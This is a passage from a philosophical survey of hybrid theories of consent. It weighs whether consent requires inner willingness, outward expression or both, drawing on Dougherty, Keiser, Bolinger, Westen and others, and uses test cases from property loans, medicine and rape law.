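Wertheimer is hard to place. In a passage that Manson quotes, he finds it difficult to see how a mental state alone could change another person's reasons for action. This rules out the mental-state view but leaves open whether an outward sign must be accompanied by real willingness. Keiser groups him with David Archard, David Owens and Dougherty as treating consent as an intentional action, which is enough for a minimal hybrid. She also cites a preface by Miller and Wertheimer for the idea that consent is an action but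 may need a certain mental state to be morally effective. On that account, the mental state is a condition of valid consent, like freedom, rather than part of consent itself, but the recipient still gains no permission without it.

Renzo lists Archard among those who require communication. Together with Keiser's description, this makes Archard a minimal hybrid theorist, since neither Renzo nor Keiser says that he also requires willingness toward the act.

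In *The possibility of consent*, Owens (2011) separates the power to consent from the significance of choice. Renzo illustrates the distinction with dental treatment, since consenting to it does not strictly entail choosing to receive it. For Owens, consent serves our interest in controlling whether an act wrongs us, and someone can consent to an act even if they have an interest in it not happening. His theory fits a minimal hybrid. It would also fit a full hybrid that understood willingness as waiving a claim, but not one that required A to choose X.

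In 2015 Dougherty required both public behaviour and an intention, which made the theory at least a minimal hybrid. By 2021 Dougherty required only that A deliberately express permission or issue a directive, such as a request. Räty notes that this kind of theory is a hybrid only if deliberately giving such a sign entails having a particular mental state. If A must know what the sign means, the theory is a minimal hybrid. Woodard reports that Dougherty is tentatively willing to drop the word "deliberately", which would leave a purely behavioural view.

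*Review of Green Light Ethics, by Hallie Liberto* (Ichikawa 2023) describes the process that Liberto's book calls "effective signaling". A must decide to send B a signal that, as she understands it, makes his behaviour respectful. The signal must also let B deliberate about X in a way that gives A effective control over whether he does it. Liberto denies that A thereby waives a right. A host who invites someone in, for example, keeps her right to control who enters, and the guest respects that right by coming with her permission. Liberto also thinks that people can consent without intending to, as long as they deliberately send the right signal. Her theory is therefore a minimal hybrid in which a belief about the signal replaces the intention to give permission. Ichikawa objects that this gives people less control over their rights than they might want.

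None of these five authors clearly requires A to be actually willing for X to happen, so their reasons for requiring expression may support a minimal hybrid but not a full one.

### Five test cases

The table applies the theories to five versions of the car example. The first column of verdicts is for a theory in which outward behaviour is enough for consent, whatever the owner intends. The owner has not made up her mind when she nods, and would have refused if she had heard the question correctly.

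| Case | Behaviour alone | Mental-state view | Minimal hybrid | Full hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She nods to music just as her friend asks for the car | Consent | No consent | No consent | No consent |
| She would rather keep the car but decides to lend it and says yes | Consent | Consent | Consent | Consent |
| She deliberately says yes while inwardly objecting | Consent | No consent | Consent | No consent |
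| She decides to lend the car and writes a letter saying so, but does not send it | No consent | Consent | No consent | No consent |
| She says yes because she mishears the question | Consent | No consent | No consent | No consent |

**The accidental nod.** Both hybrids deny that the owner consented, because she did not mean anything by her nod. This seems right, but Woodard questions whether Dougherty can consistently agree, since Dougherty thinks consent can cover things A did not mean to allow. In Woodard's example, the owner of a summer house tells a guest to bring his dog, which she believes is a golden retriever but is actually a Labrador. Dougherty thinks she has consented to the Labrador, even if she privately intended the guest not to bring one. Woodard asks why A's intention should determine whether she consents if it does not determine what she consents to. Dougherty answers that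 careless behaviour could not justify something as serious as sexual contact. Woodard replies that such contact could be wrong for other reasons even if someone had accidentally consented to it.

**The reluctant yes.** The owner consents on both hybrid theories, provided that willingness does not mean desire. She has decided to let her friend borrow the car, and she intentionally says so. A theorist who required her to want her friend to take the car would have to deny that she consented, and also that many patients consent to treatment they dread.

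**The insincere yes.** The owner intends her friend to take her words as permission, which is enough for consent on a minimal hybrid but not on a full one, because she does not accept the loan. A full hybrid theorist can still say that the friend does her no wrong by taking the car, using an argument from Renzo, who defends a form of the mental-state view. Renzo argues that people forfeit their claim if they intentionally mislead someone about their willingness, since otherwise they could turn honest people into wrongdoers by lying. The forfeiture would need conditions, however. If someone feigns willingness because a third party is threatening them, it would be harsh to say that they have lost their claim by lying.

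**The unsent letter.** Writing a letter is outward conduct, but the owner has not yet tried to tell her friend anything. Dougherty discusses a similar case about abandoning property. Harriet leaves a scarf at Ian's party and decides that it is not worth collecting, but she changes her mind before telling anyone and asks for it back. Dougherty thinks the scarf is still hers, because people remain free to reconsider until they indicate their decision. Similarly, the owner can tear up her letter without having to take back any permission. If she posts the letter and it gets lost, she has consented on the attempt standard but not on the evidence or understanding standards.

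Suppose the friend asks to take the car and the owner thinks he is asking to take the cart. She says yes intentionally, but she does not intend to permit him to take the car. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* describes a man who says yes because he thinks a woman is asking whether he is warm enough, when she is proposing to kiss him. It argues that his yes is not even a token of consent. To give valid consent, a person must understand that they are consenting, how to exercise their right to give or refuse consent, and what the other person is asking, but they need not understand everything about the act.

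It is harder to say whether someone consents if they hear the question but misunderstand a word in it. In an example Ichikawa discusses, a patient tells medical staff he knows what a biopsy is and agrees to one, but he thinks it is only an internal examination and does not realise that the doctors will remove tissue. Liberto says he does not consent, because what the doctors do is so different from what he had in mind. Ichikawa is not convinced, since people who use medical terms usually mean what experts mean by them, even if they are confused about the details. If so, the patient intentionally gave permission for a biopsy, and a minimal hybrid theorist may have to say that he consented. A full hybrid theorist can accept Ichikawa's point about the word and still deny that the patient consented, because he was never willing for anyone to remove tissue.

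## Arguments for requiring both

A hybrid theorist has to argue that willingness without expression is not consent, and that expression without willingness is not consent either. An argument for only one of these claims is compatible with a simpler theory that requires just expression or just willingness. Four lines of argument aim to establish both claims, though some support only a minimal hybrid, on which a person consents by intentionally expressing permission, whatever she thinks of the act.

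### Agency and observability

According to Bolinger, a theory of consent faces two demands, agency and observability. Consent changes the boundaries of a person's rights, so it must involve her own moral agency, which most theorists take to require some inner attitude or intention. The recipient must also be able to tell whether she has consented, and so must third parties, who have some reason to help her recover a mug that someone took without asking but not one that she lent.

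A hybrid theorist can turn these demands into an argument:

1. A person consents only if she exercises her own agency in giving permission.
2. She does this only if she inwardly accepts the act.
3. Other people must be able to tell whether she has consented.
4. They can tell only if she expresses her acceptance.
5. So consent requires both acceptance and its expression.

The marital exemption in rape law provides some support for the second premise. Ferzan considers two objections to the exemption. One is that a woman can agree to future sex by marrying, but an agreement with no time limit is too broad to be valid. Ferzan thinks most people have a simpler objection, that women who marry do not in fact agree to this. If consent were only a public performance, a society could decide that "I do" counts as consent to sex, even if the bride had accepted no such thing.

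This shows that words alone are not enough, but not that real acceptance is necessary. A woman who deliberately says yes while inwardly objecting has also exercised her agency. The second premise is therefore more secure if it requires only an intention to give permission, and the argument then supports a minimal hybrid.

Bolinger defends observability by imagining a world without consent. In this world, surgery is permissible if the patient has a stable and autonomous desire for it, and otherwise violates his rights. A patient asks a conscientious surgeon for an operation that would improve his life but is not necessary. He is sincere, but he may discover partway through that he did not really want it. If so, the surgeon will have wronged him and may owe him compensation. She wrongs nobody by declining, so she might reasonably refuse, leaving the patient without the operation. His assurances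 would reduce the risk that she wrongs him, but could not eliminate it.

Consent solves this problem by letting the patient take over the risk. If the patient consents, the surgeon does not wrong him, even if the patient is mistaken about his own desires. Bolinger compares the patient to a lawmaker who sets the rules for how others may treat him. People can follow such rules only if they can find out what the rules are before acting, and the rules do not change without their being able to tell.

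However, a hybrid theory does not meet the demand in the third premise. As Bolinger points out, if consent requires any inner state, other people cannot observe whether someone has consented. The surgeon can hear the patient say yes, but she cannot see whether he accepts the operation. On a full hybrid theory, if he does not accept it, she lacks his consent, so his yes is again only evidence of consent. A minimal hybrid theory has a similar problem, because an intention to give permission also cannot be observed.

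On a hybrid theory, the surgeon knows that she does not have the patient's consent if he has expressed nothing, whereas on the mental-state view he may have consented silently. She also faces less risk than in Bolinger's imagined world, because people usually know what they have decided better than they know what they will turn out to have wanted. But even when the patient says yes, she cannot be certain that he has consented.

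The hybrid theorist could require only that other people have good evidence of consent. But a mental-state theorist can accept that requirement, since both sides agree that the surgeon should not operate without evidence. Bolinger instead keeps the stronger requirement and rejects the second premise, concluding that communicating consent is ordinarily enough.

### Primary and dignitary harm

Another way to defend a hybrid theory is to ask which harms consent prevents. Westen compares two invented cases. In "Terrorized Susan", a violent man orders the woman he lives with to persuade a passer-by to have sex with her, and threatens to beat her severely if she does not try hard enough. She hides her fear while he watches from behind a door, and the passer-by believes that she is willing.

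In "Undercover Mark", Mark's partner has tortured him into submitting to sex and says he will do so again the next night. The police tell Mark that local juries seldom convict in such cases without injuries or a videotape, so Mark offers to put surveillance equipment in the house. He can call for help whenever he wants. The next night he considers calling but decides to go through with the encounter, pretending throughout to be terrified.

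Westen supposes that both cases arise under a law against sex without consent or with consent given in fear of bodily harm. If consent is an attitude, the passer-by committed rape unless he lacked mens rea, because Susan did not freely accept what happened. Mark's partner committed only attempted rape, because Mark was not acting out of fear. If consent is an expression, the passer-by committed no offence and Mark's partner committed rape. Susan's boyfriend is guilty under either definition.

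Ferzan and Westen adapt a third case from *People v. Hunt*, a 1970s California prosecution. A woman accepts a lift from a stranger. When he prepares to leave the freeway early, she remembers the rape and murder of a friend in the same area and becomes convinced that he will rape her, although he has made no threat. She pretends to be interested in him and suggests sex, hoping that he will let her live if he expects to see her again. Afterwards he drives her to a garage, where she tells the staff that he raped her. Three days later, while she is talking to detectives, he phones to ask her for a date.

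Ferzan and Westen think he would probably escape conviction however the law defined consent, because prosecutors would struggle to prove that he should have known she was afraid. But the definition affects whether she was a victim of rape. They think a Canadian court would say she was, even if it excused him. Washington State defines consent as words or conduct indicating freely given agreement, so a court there would have to say that she suffered no harm that its rape law aims to prevent. The Canadian court would be assuming that her fear was enough to make her choice unfree, although nobody had threatened her.

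Westen explains these differences by distinguishing two harms. A person suffers the primary harm of rape if they have sex without choosing it in their own mind with enough competence, knowledge and freedom. They suffer a dignitary harm if someone shows contempt for their sexual autonomy by having sex with them when he believes, or ought to believe, that they are unwilling. Susan's boyfriend causes her both harms. The passer-by and the driver are involved in the primary harm but do not inflict the dignitary one. On the night of the recording, Mark suffers only the dignitary harm.

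Westen does not use this distinction to defend a hybrid theory, but it suggests the following argument:

1. If a person consents to an act, they should suffer neither harm from it.
2. They avoid the primary harm only if they freely accept the act.
3. They avoid the dignitary harm only if they express free acceptance.
4. So consent requires both free acceptance and its expression.

Unlike the argument from agency, this one supports a full hybrid. Susan and the hitchhiker both intentionally express permission, but neither freely accepts the act. If a hybrid theorist requires both the attitude and its expression to be free, none of the three cases involves consent. The table shows the offence each man would have committed.

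| Defendant | Harm to the other person | Attitudinal definition | Expressive definition | Hybrid definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susan's boyfriend | Primary and dignitary | Rape | Rape | Rape |
| The passer-by | Primary | Rape, unless he lacked mens rea | No offence | Rape, unless he lacked mens rea |
| The driver | Primary | Rape, unless he lacked mens rea | No offence | Rape, unless he lacked mens rea |
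| Mark's partner | Dignitary | Attempted rape | Rape | Rape |

The hybrid definition gives people the widest protection. It allows a court to recognise the hitchhiker as a victim of rape, which an expressive definition would not, and to convict Mark's partner of the completed crime, which an attitudinal definition would not.

But this means that Susan's boyfriend and Mark's partner commit the same offence, although only Susan had sex she had not freely chosen. Westen compares the choice of definition to the difference between murder and larceny. If two people do everything they can to kill and only one succeeds, that one is guilty of murder and the other of attempted murder at most. But someone who takes another person's property and carries it away, meaning to keep it for good, is guilty of larceny even if the owner later recovers it. Rape resembles murder under an attitudinal definition,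 since the completed crime requires the primary harm, and larceny under an expressive one. Under a hybrid definition, either harm is enough for the completed crime, so we can no longer tell from a conviction whether the victim suffered the primary harm.

How much this matters depends on whether the results of a crime should affect its punishment. Westen contrasts two legal philosophers. Andrew Ashworth holds that offenders deserve punishment only for their criminal intent and their willingness to act on it, so it is unjust to punish them more because harm resulted. Antony Duff thinks harm affects both what offenders deserve and how people should respond. In his view, people can feel relief if nobody was harmed, but should grieve for a victim who was.

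Neither position gives much support to a hybrid definition. If Duff is right, courts need the distinction between attempted and completed rape that the hybrid removes. If Ashworth is right, attempts deserve the same punishment as completed crimes, so the law could punish Mark's partner just as severely under an attitudinal definition, and the hybrid would change only the name of the partner's offence.

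Legislators could restore the distinction with the graded offences that Dougherty suggests, a serious one of sex without willingness and a lesser one of sex without communicated consent. But each offence would depend on only one of the two elements, so the law would not need a definition of consent that combined them.

Ferzan also gives a reason to doubt the first premise. She agrees that it is disrespectful to have sex with someone without knowing whether they are willing, but does not think this disrespect is the main wrong of rape. People can disrespect their partners in many ways, such as by fantasising about somebody else during sex, and we do not usually conclude that the partner has not consented. A hybrid theorist therefore needs to explain why avoiding the dignitary harm is part of consent, and not just part of treating people well.

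### Acting for the right reason

Wall (2019), in *Justifying and Excusing Sex*, argues that willingness and expression contribute to permission in different ways. Wall draws on Joseph Raz and John Gardner's distinction between guiding and explanatory reasons. A guiding reason is a fact that bears on whether someone should act, while an explanatory reason is the consideration that actually leads them to act. On Gardner's account, an act is justified only if at least one guiding reason in its favour was also the person's explanatory reason. Suppose a surgeon cuts a patient open out of malice and happens to find a tumour that needs removing. The tumour was a good reason to operate, but it does not justify what the surgeon did because it was not why he operated.

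Wall applies this to sex, treating sexual penetration as a wrong that always needs a justification:

1. Sexual penetration is wrong unless the person who does it has a justification.
2. He has a justification only if there is a guiding reason that permits the act and he acts for that reason.
3. The other person's willingness provides the guiding reason.
4. Their expression of willingness allows him to act for that reason.
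5. So he needs both their willingness and its expression.

Expression can also provide an excuse. If someone expresses willingness they do not have, the recipient has no justification but may have an excuse, because his mistake was reasonable. This fits Westen's cases well. The passer-by acts wrongly but has an excuse, because Susan appeared willing. Mark's partner has neither a justification nor an excuse, because the partner did not know Mark was willing and went ahead despite what looked like terror.

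The first premise is the most controversial. Victor Tadros denies that there is any reason against consensual sex that consent must outweigh. The legal scholar Vera Bergelson says that having sex with someone, visiting their home or taking their property is wrongful or regrettable only if they do not consent. Gardner, whose account of justification Wall uses, thinks bodily harm is unwelcome even if the person agrees to it, whereas sex is unwelcome only if it is not consensual. If these critics are right, having sex with a willing partner needs no justification, so it does not matter for this purpose whether the person acted for the right reason.

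Wall answers that penetration infringes self-ownership, a person's right to control their own body. This seems to assume what the critics deny, since someone who freely agrees to sex is arguably exercising that control. Wall's argument is more plausible for surgery, where the patient suffers a wound even if he consents. The argument is hard to extend to borrowing a car or swapping seats on a flight, because neither is bad in itself, so a hybrid theory of consent in general would need a different basis.

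The conclusion also does not follow from the fourth premise. A person can act because someone else is willing even if the other person has not expressed it, as in Renzo's example of a device that lights up when a car's owner gives up her claim to it. A person can also hear a clear yes and not care about it. Wall's second premise requires the recipient to respond to the other person's willingness. Expression usually makes this possible, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

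McJunkin (2026), in *Consent & Causation*, discusses recipients of consent who do not care whether they have it. Under most American rape laws, the test is whether consent was present. McJunkin argues that the test should be whether consent caused the sex. In the Texas case, in which a woman agreed to submit to an armed intruder if he used a condom, McJunkin thinks the man would probably have gone ahead without her agreement, so it gave her no control over whether he had sex with her. For McJunkin, consent makes sex permissible only if it is among the other person's main reasons for acting.

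This supports part of Wall's argument, because both authors think that what the recipient may do depends partly on why he does it. But McJunkin bases this connection on communication rather than inner willingness, on the grounds that only communicated consent can give another person a reason to act. If a woman says yes insincerely and a man acts because of her answer, Wall would say he has at most an excuse. McJunkin's reasoning seems to imply that he has permission, provided nothing else invalidates her consent.

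McJunkin also asks for more than any hybrid theorist does. Suppose a woman is willing and freely says so, but the man would have ignored a refusal. She consents on the mental-state, behavioural and hybrid views. But McJunkin thinks the man fails to respect her autonomy, because her choice made no difference to what he did. A mental-state theorist could reply that he is culpable for being ready to ignore a refusal but has not wronged her. Either way, the problem is his motives, and requiring more of her would not solve it.

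### The comparison with promising

The best-known argument for requiring communication comes from Dougherty's article *Yes Means Yes* (2015), which compares consent with promising. Someone who silently resolves to help a friend move house has not promised to do so, however firm her resolution. To make a promise, she must tell the friend. Combined with Dougherty's view that consent must be intentional, the comparison leads to a hybrid theory:

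1. A person can bind herself by a promise only if she communicates it.
2. Consent is like promising, because it also lets people change what they owe each other at will.
3. So a person can give consent only by communicating it.
4. A person cannot consent unintentionally.
5. So consent requires both an intention and its communication.

Dougherty limits this conclusion to high-stakes cases such as sex, and requires only some public behaviour in other cases. The argument matters for affirmative consent rules at many American universities, which require people to communicate their agreement before any sexual contact. The essay *why communication is needed for consent* (2016) explains that if consent must be communicated, these rules only enforce what is already morally required. If consent is an attitude, the rules reduce risk by requiring more than morality does.

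Even if the comparison between consent and promising succeeds, it does not support a full hybrid. Ferzan notes that on the performative view of promising, a person who says "I promise" with her fingers crossed has still made a promise. If consent works the same way, a person who says yes while inwardly objecting has still consented. A close resemblance to promising therefore makes it harder to maintain that consent requires real willingness.

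Alexander and colleagues agree with Dougherty that promises require communication but think that consent is different. According to *Does morally valid consent require communication?* (Smith, 2024), they object that promises create obligations and consent does not, so the rules for one need not apply to the other. This difference may explain why promises need communication. Someone who consents only gives up a complaint of her own, but a promise is useful largely because the other person can plan around it, which they cannot do unless they know about it.

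Smith replies that consent does create obligations. For instance, an owner who has lent a friend her car for the weekend might owe him some warning before taking it back. But that obligation seems to exist because he is relying on what she told him. It is not clear that she would owe him anything if she had decided to lend him the car but never said so.

Ferzan thinks consent is more like abandoning property. If the owner of a bicycle decides to abandon it, she gives up her right to it, even if she tells nobody. Someone who then takes it has not stolen it, though he might be guilty of attempted theft if he believed he was stealing. Dougherty disagrees about abandonment and also doubts that we can learn much about sex from the ethics of property. Ferzan had anticipated this second objection. She accepts that unwanted sex is far worse than a trampled lawn, but argues that anyone who relies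 on this difference must show that permission itself works differently in the two cases.

Releasing someone from a promise might be a closer comparison than either, since it also removes a duty that one person owes to another. Suppose a woman has promised to drive her brother to the airport, and he decides, without telling anyone, to take the train. She then forgets to come. A mental-state theorist can say that he had already released her, so she was careless but did not break a duty to him. A behavioural theorist can say that she was still bound by her promise because he had not told her. People who disagree about silent consent will probably disagree about this case too.

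### Blame without a wrong

Alexander and colleagues offer another explanation of why it seems wrong to act on unexpressed consent. In an example of theirs that Dougherty quotes, a woman wants to have sex with a man but fears that he will think less of her if she shows it, so she resists his advances. He continues anyway, and she is delighted. They say he did not wrong her, because she was willing. But if he believed there was a significant risk that she was not, he acted culpably, and a court might appropriately convict him of attempted sexual assault.

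Ferzan makes the same argument. On this account, our disapproval of the man is a judgment about his culpability, not evidence that the woman did not consent. The law can punish him without making expression part of consent. This challenges all four arguments for a hybrid theory, because a mental-state theorist can condemn the surgeon who operates without asking, and can hold Mark's partner responsible for an attempt, while maintaining that willingness alone is consent.

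Dougherty thinks the woman's resistance makes this example needlessly controversial, and substitutes a case in which a shy man and a shy woman are both willing to have sex but do not say so. The man assumes that the woman would refuse if she were unwilling, and they have sex. Dougherty holds that the sex is not consensual, because her failure to object is too ambiguous to count as consent, but that it is much less bad than sex against someone's will.

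Attempt liability does not remove the disagreement about this case. The man believes the woman is willing, so he is not attempting to have sex with an unwilling person. If his belief is reasonable, a mental-state theorist can say he has done nothing wrong and deserves no blame. A hybrid theorist who agrees with Dougherty about silence has to say he has wronged her, even though she was willing and he had some reason to think so. That is hard to believe, and a hybrid theorist might prefer to count silence as an expression of willingness in some circumstances. Ferzan thinks many people who require expression already do this, but counting silence makes the requirement less protective.

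Alexander and colleagues also describe a man who correctly believes that a woman is willing, but he does not realise that she has told him so. If consent requires communication, he thinks he lacks her consent, so he is attempting non-consensual sex. They find this implausible. Dougherty replies that this implication is a problem only for someone who already denies that communication is necessary.

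The appeal to attempts works best when a person suspects that the other is unwilling. It works less well when he never considers whether the other is willing. He is then neither trying to act against anyone's will nor knowingly taking a risk, so his act is hard to describe as an attempt. Wall is worried about people like this, who do not take the other person's expression of willingness into account when deciding what to do. Legislators could respond by making it an offence to go ahead without checking. This would require people to look for evidence of willingness without making that evidence part of consent.

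## Objections and rival ways of combining the two

A man who goes ahead without checking may do something wrong even if the other person turns out to be willing. Keiser thinks this is because willingness and expression remove two different wrongs. She argues that hybrid theorists hide this difference by merging the two into a single condition, and that this condition is too strict.

### Two duties instead of one

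On Keiser's account, something plays the role of consent if it manifests the consent-giver's agency, is about a particular act, and releases the recipient from a duty he owes her. She argues that willingness and expression can each play this role. In the car case, her view implies that the friend has a duty not to take the car against the owner's will and a duty not to run an unjustified risk of doing so. If the owner is willing, the friend does not act against her will by taking the car. If she says yes, he has good evidence that she is willing, so the risk is low enough to be acceptable.

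The duty not to risk acting against someone's will derives from the duty not to act against it, since the risk matters only because acting against a person's will would wrong them. But a person can breach either duty alone. A friend who takes the car without knowing that the owner has silently agreed breaches only the duty about risk. A friend who takes it after the owner's insincere yes breaches, through bad luck, only the duty not to act against her will. Keiser concludes that consent is more than one kind of thing. Her view, consent pluralism, treats willingness and expression as independent sources of permission. Either can fail to make an act permissible without the other, so we have to weigh both in each context.

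She first objects that the hybrid view obscures this structure. She writes that requiring willingness and expression together "does not create a new moral reason" but only adds up two existing ones.

A hybrid theorist can reply that one requirement may serve two purposes. In many places, a valid will needs both the testator's intention and witnesses' signatures. The intention makes the will the testator's own and the witnesses guard against fraud, yet lawyers still find the idea of a valid will useful. But "no consent" then covers a breach of either duty or both, a problem that a hybrid definition of rape also had. The theorist could recover the distinction by saying how consent failed in each case, but would then be using Keiser's two duties to explain the failure.

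Keiser's account has a weakness. Suppose the owner's sister, whom the friend has every reason to trust, truthfully tells him that the owner is happy to lend the car. His risk of acting against the owner's will is now about as low as if the owner had told him herself. But the sister cannot release him from duties he owes the owner. He seems to have complied with his duty about risk rather than been released from it. The owner's own yes might work the same way, by giving him evidence that lets him comply. If so, only willingness plays the role that Keiser assigns to consent, and a mental-state theorist can accept what she says about risk. A hybrid theorist who wants expression to be part of consent needs a reason other than the risk of a mistake.

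### Whether taking a risk wrongs anyone

Mental-state theorists say that someone who acts on unexpressed willingness is culpable but has wronged nobody. Keiser answers that a person's culpability for one wrong can involve committing another. It is wrong to fire into a crowd even if the bullets hit nobody, and to blow up a building without checking that it is empty, even if it turns out to be. Similarly, a man who takes a serious and unjustified risk of having sex with an unwilling person does something wrong, even if she is in fact willing.

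A mental-state theorist might accept this but deny that he wrongs *her*. Keiser responds with a test from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. If someone breaks a duty he owes to you, you can legitimately blame him and hold him to account. Suppose someone fires a partly loaded gun at another person's head without knowing whether there is a bullet in the chamber, and it turns out to be empty. The person he aimed at can hold him to account. Keiser thinks the same is true of someone whose partner took an unjustified risk of acting against her will.

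The gun case is persuasive, and the duty it supports is more flexible than a requirement of expression. In Dougherty's case of the shy couple, a hybrid theorist has to say that the man wrongs the woman unless her silence counts as expression. Keiser can say that whether he wrongs her depends on how good his grounds were for thinking she was willing. Keiser adds that people who hardly know each other will usually need some outward sign.

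The mental-state theorist could still say that taking the risk wrongs the other person in a way unrelated to consent. Ferzan, for instance, treats it as disrespect. Keiser thinks this reply begs the question, since willingness and expression fit the role of consent equally well. But if good evidence from any source satisfies the duty about risk, as it did when the sister spoke to the friend, the mental-state theorist has an independent reason to treat willingness and expression differently.

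Behavioural theorists may want to deny that acting on an insincere yes wrongs anyone. Keiser considers a version of this reply on which the recipient's beliefs or evidence determine what he may do. If his beliefs determine it, a man does nothing wrong when he believes, without good reason, that his partner is willing. If his existing evidence determines it, he has no duty to look for more, even when a mistake would be serious. On both versions, the consent-giver can influence what he may do only by influencing his beliefs or evidence. Keiser objects that the permission then no longer comes from the consent-giver's agency.

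A minimal hybrid theorist can avoid these objections by holding that an insincere yes gives permission because the consent-giver deliberately said it, whatever the recipient believes. Keiser would have to show that the recipient still wrongs her when she has knowingly told him to go ahead.

### Permission without expression

Keiser's second objection is that hybrid theorists require expression even where it is unnecessary. In her example, Mona and Lisa are long-term partners who trust each other. One morning Lisa sleeps through her alarm and Mona wakes her with a kiss, which Lisa mentally accepts. Lisa has said and done nothing to permit the kiss, but Mona knows her well enough to be confident that she does not mind. Keiser concludes that Mona does not wrong Lisa, because she neither acts against Lisa's will nor takes an unjustified risk.

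Keiser assumes that people can have preferences while asleep. This is plausible if willingness means only not being opposed to something, as in her simplified theory, but less so if willingness is a decision, because someone who is asleep is not deciding anything. But Keiser also suggests imagining that Lisa is pretending to be asleep. Lisa can then decide to accept the kiss without giving any sign of it, which makes this version harder for a hybrid theorist to answer.

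One reply is that Lisa already expressed her willingness through her past conduct. Keiser rejects this because circumstances and preferences keep changing, and agreeing to sexual activity once does not mean agreeing to it every time. She is right, but a standing permission can be narrow and easy to withdraw. If Lisa once told Mona that she likes to wake up to a kiss, it is natural to say that she gave permission and has not withdrawn it.

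The reply is weaker if Lisa has never mentioned the subject and has only seemed to enjoy such kisses. Her reactions are good evidence of what she will accept, but she did not mean them as permission. A hybrid theorist who counts them as expression will find it hard to explain why an owner does not consent when she recites a line from a play that happens to match her decision. Even Dougherty's weaker requirement for low-stakes cases includes some public behaviour.

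The hybrid theorist could instead say that Lisa has not consented but that Mona does nothing wrong, perhaps because partners need not ask before every kiss. But if Lisa had come to dislike these kisses without telling Mona, Keiser would say that Mona wrongs her, though blamelessly. If so, Lisa's attitude determines whether the kiss wrongs her, which is the role theorists usually give to consent. Keiser's example therefore makes it hard to hold that permission always requires both willingness and its expression. It does not count against requiring both when the people are strangers or when a mistake would be serious.

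Keiser also doesn't claim to have shown that expression can be enough without willingness. In a note, she says that she is less sure about this, and that showing either element to be unnecessary is enough to show that the hybrid view is too strict. Her uncertainty brings pluralism closer to the hybrid view than it first appears. If acting against someone's will always wrongs them in cases where consent matters, the recipient avoids wronging the consent-giver only if she is willing and he has good enough evidence of it. Like a full hybrid, this requires two things, but it replaces expression with evidence. Between strangers, the evidence will usually have to be an expression, though Mona has other evidence.

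### Whether people consent before they speak

Keiser holds that expression matters because it is evidence of willingness. *Permissive consent* argues that this misdescribes what people do when they give permission. Manson mainly argues against the mental-state view, which holds that a person's consent is already complete in her mind when she reports it to others.

The argument relies on a distinction that Manson takes from the philosopher David Enoch. If two people are walking under an umbrella and one says that the rain has stopped, the speaker only "triggers" a reason the listener already had to put the umbrella down whenever the rain stopped. A colonel who orders a soldier to attack, by contrast, changes the soldier's reasons "robustly". The colonel intends the order to give the soldier a duty, the soldier to recognise this intention, and the duty to depend on that recognition.

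An accident cannot have this effect. If the colonel unknowingly sends a prepared message that reads "attack now", the colonel has not given an order, although the troops who obey the message are not to blame. Authority is also necessary. A dictator's son who holds no military rank can frighten soldiers into attacking a village, but he makes a threat rather than giving an order.

Orders create duties, whereas consent removes them, so Manson considers a colonel who calls off an attack. Calling it off removes the soldiers' duty to attack, and Manson thinks it would be odd if this worked differently from the original order. He concludes that consent also changes reasons robustly. An owner who has decided to lend her car has not yet consented, just as a person who has decided to make a promise has not yet promised. When the owner says "take it", she is giving consent, not reporting that she gave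 it earlier. Manson also imagines a surgeon who receives a signed consent form, thanks the patient, and promises to take the information into account when deciding whether treatment is permissible. The reply is strange because the patient has already settled that question by signing.

The comparison is open to doubt. A colonel has to call off an attack publicly because he ordered it publicly, but the owner's claim to her car did not come from anything she said. Renzo objects more generally that people who draw such comparisons are assuming their conclusion. Someone who likens consent to promising or commanding assumes that it requires communication, while someone who likens it to abandoning property assumes that it does not.

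Manson initially presents his argument as an objection to hybrid theories in general, but he later limits it to "certain variants", citing the philosopher H. M. Malm. The argument is most damaging to a theory on which the owner first waives her claim in her mind and then signals that she has done so, because the claim is already waived before her words could have any effect on it.

The minimal hybrid avoids this objection because it already treats the intentional expression as what gives permission. It closely resembles Manson's own view, though he has a more specific account of the intention. A full hybrid theorist can also avoid the objection by understanding willingness as acquiescence rather than waiver. On this version, the owner's words release her friend from his duty, but only if she really accepts the loan. Her acceptance is a condition for the words to work, much like freedom from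 threats. The theorist must still disagree with Manson about the employee who insincerely invites her boss to ride her motorbike. Manson shows at most that permission for the ride requires an intentional outward act, which leaves open whether such an act is always enough.

### Communication as another way to consent

Bolinger objects to any theory that makes an inner state necessary for consent, including both kinds of hybrid, because other people cannot observe that state. As a result, she argues, well-meaning people lack the information they need to avoid wronging others, and the community needs a fair way to decide who bears the burden of their mistakes. She thinks excuses are no substitute for permission. Someone deciding whether to act wants to know if the act is permissible, and expecting others to excuse her is no reason to think it is.

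Her solution is a disjunctive account of consent. A consents to B's doing X if either of the following is true:

- **Intentional consent:** A does whatever the correct theory of ordinary, intentional consent requires.
- **Communicated consent:** A communicates that she has done this, and she does not cancel the message.

Bolinger leaves open what intentional consent requires, so mental-state, behavioural or hybrid theorists could fill in the details. She adds a clause about communication, under which A can consent even if she lacks the attitude or intention that their theory requires. B gains no permission from A's message if his best evidence undermines it. Bolinger models the account on promising, since an apparently sincere promise binds the speaker even if she did not intend to commit herself.

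A person can communicate consent in Bolinger's sense without meaning to. Following the philosopher Brian Skyrms, she says that an action signals that something is true if seeing the action should make others more confident of it. What an action signals depends on the community's practice and the context. In parts of the American Midwest, for example, a siren at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday signals a test of the tornado alarm, but at any other time it signals a tornado. Bolinger applies this to Adele, a visitor who wanders into a silent auction and raises her hand without knowing that this means placing a bid. In her view, the auctioneer has Adele's consent to record a bid unless he can tell that she does not understand.

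It would be alarming if people could consent to surgery this easily, so Bolinger adds two limits. Most members of the community must know that the behaviour signals consent and expect others to know it, and people must be able to avoid the behaviour without undue burden. That burden includes everything a person would have to give up, over a lifetime, to avoid sending the signal whenever she is unwilling. The more serious the act, the easier the signal must be to avoid, so a person can more easily consent by accident to lending a car than to an operation.

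These limits allow Bolinger to reject some conventions that many people follow. A community might treat a lack of resistance as consent to sex, but resisting can be difficult and dangerous, so passivity cannot give permission. If a weak signal such as flirting leaves room for a serious mistake and asking would be easy, Bolinger thinks the recipient must ask.

Bolinger also explains why a threat defeats consent. If B threatens A until she says yes, he has reason to doubt that she means it, and he has made it too hard for her to refuse. This explanation applies less clearly when somebody else makes the threat. In "Terrorized Susan", the passer-by has no evidence of the boyfriend's threats, and most people can easily avoid inviting a stranger to have sex. Bolinger would have to say that the signal fails because Susan in particular could not safely avoid giving it. A full hybrid theorist can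 say more simply that Susan did not freely accept what happened.

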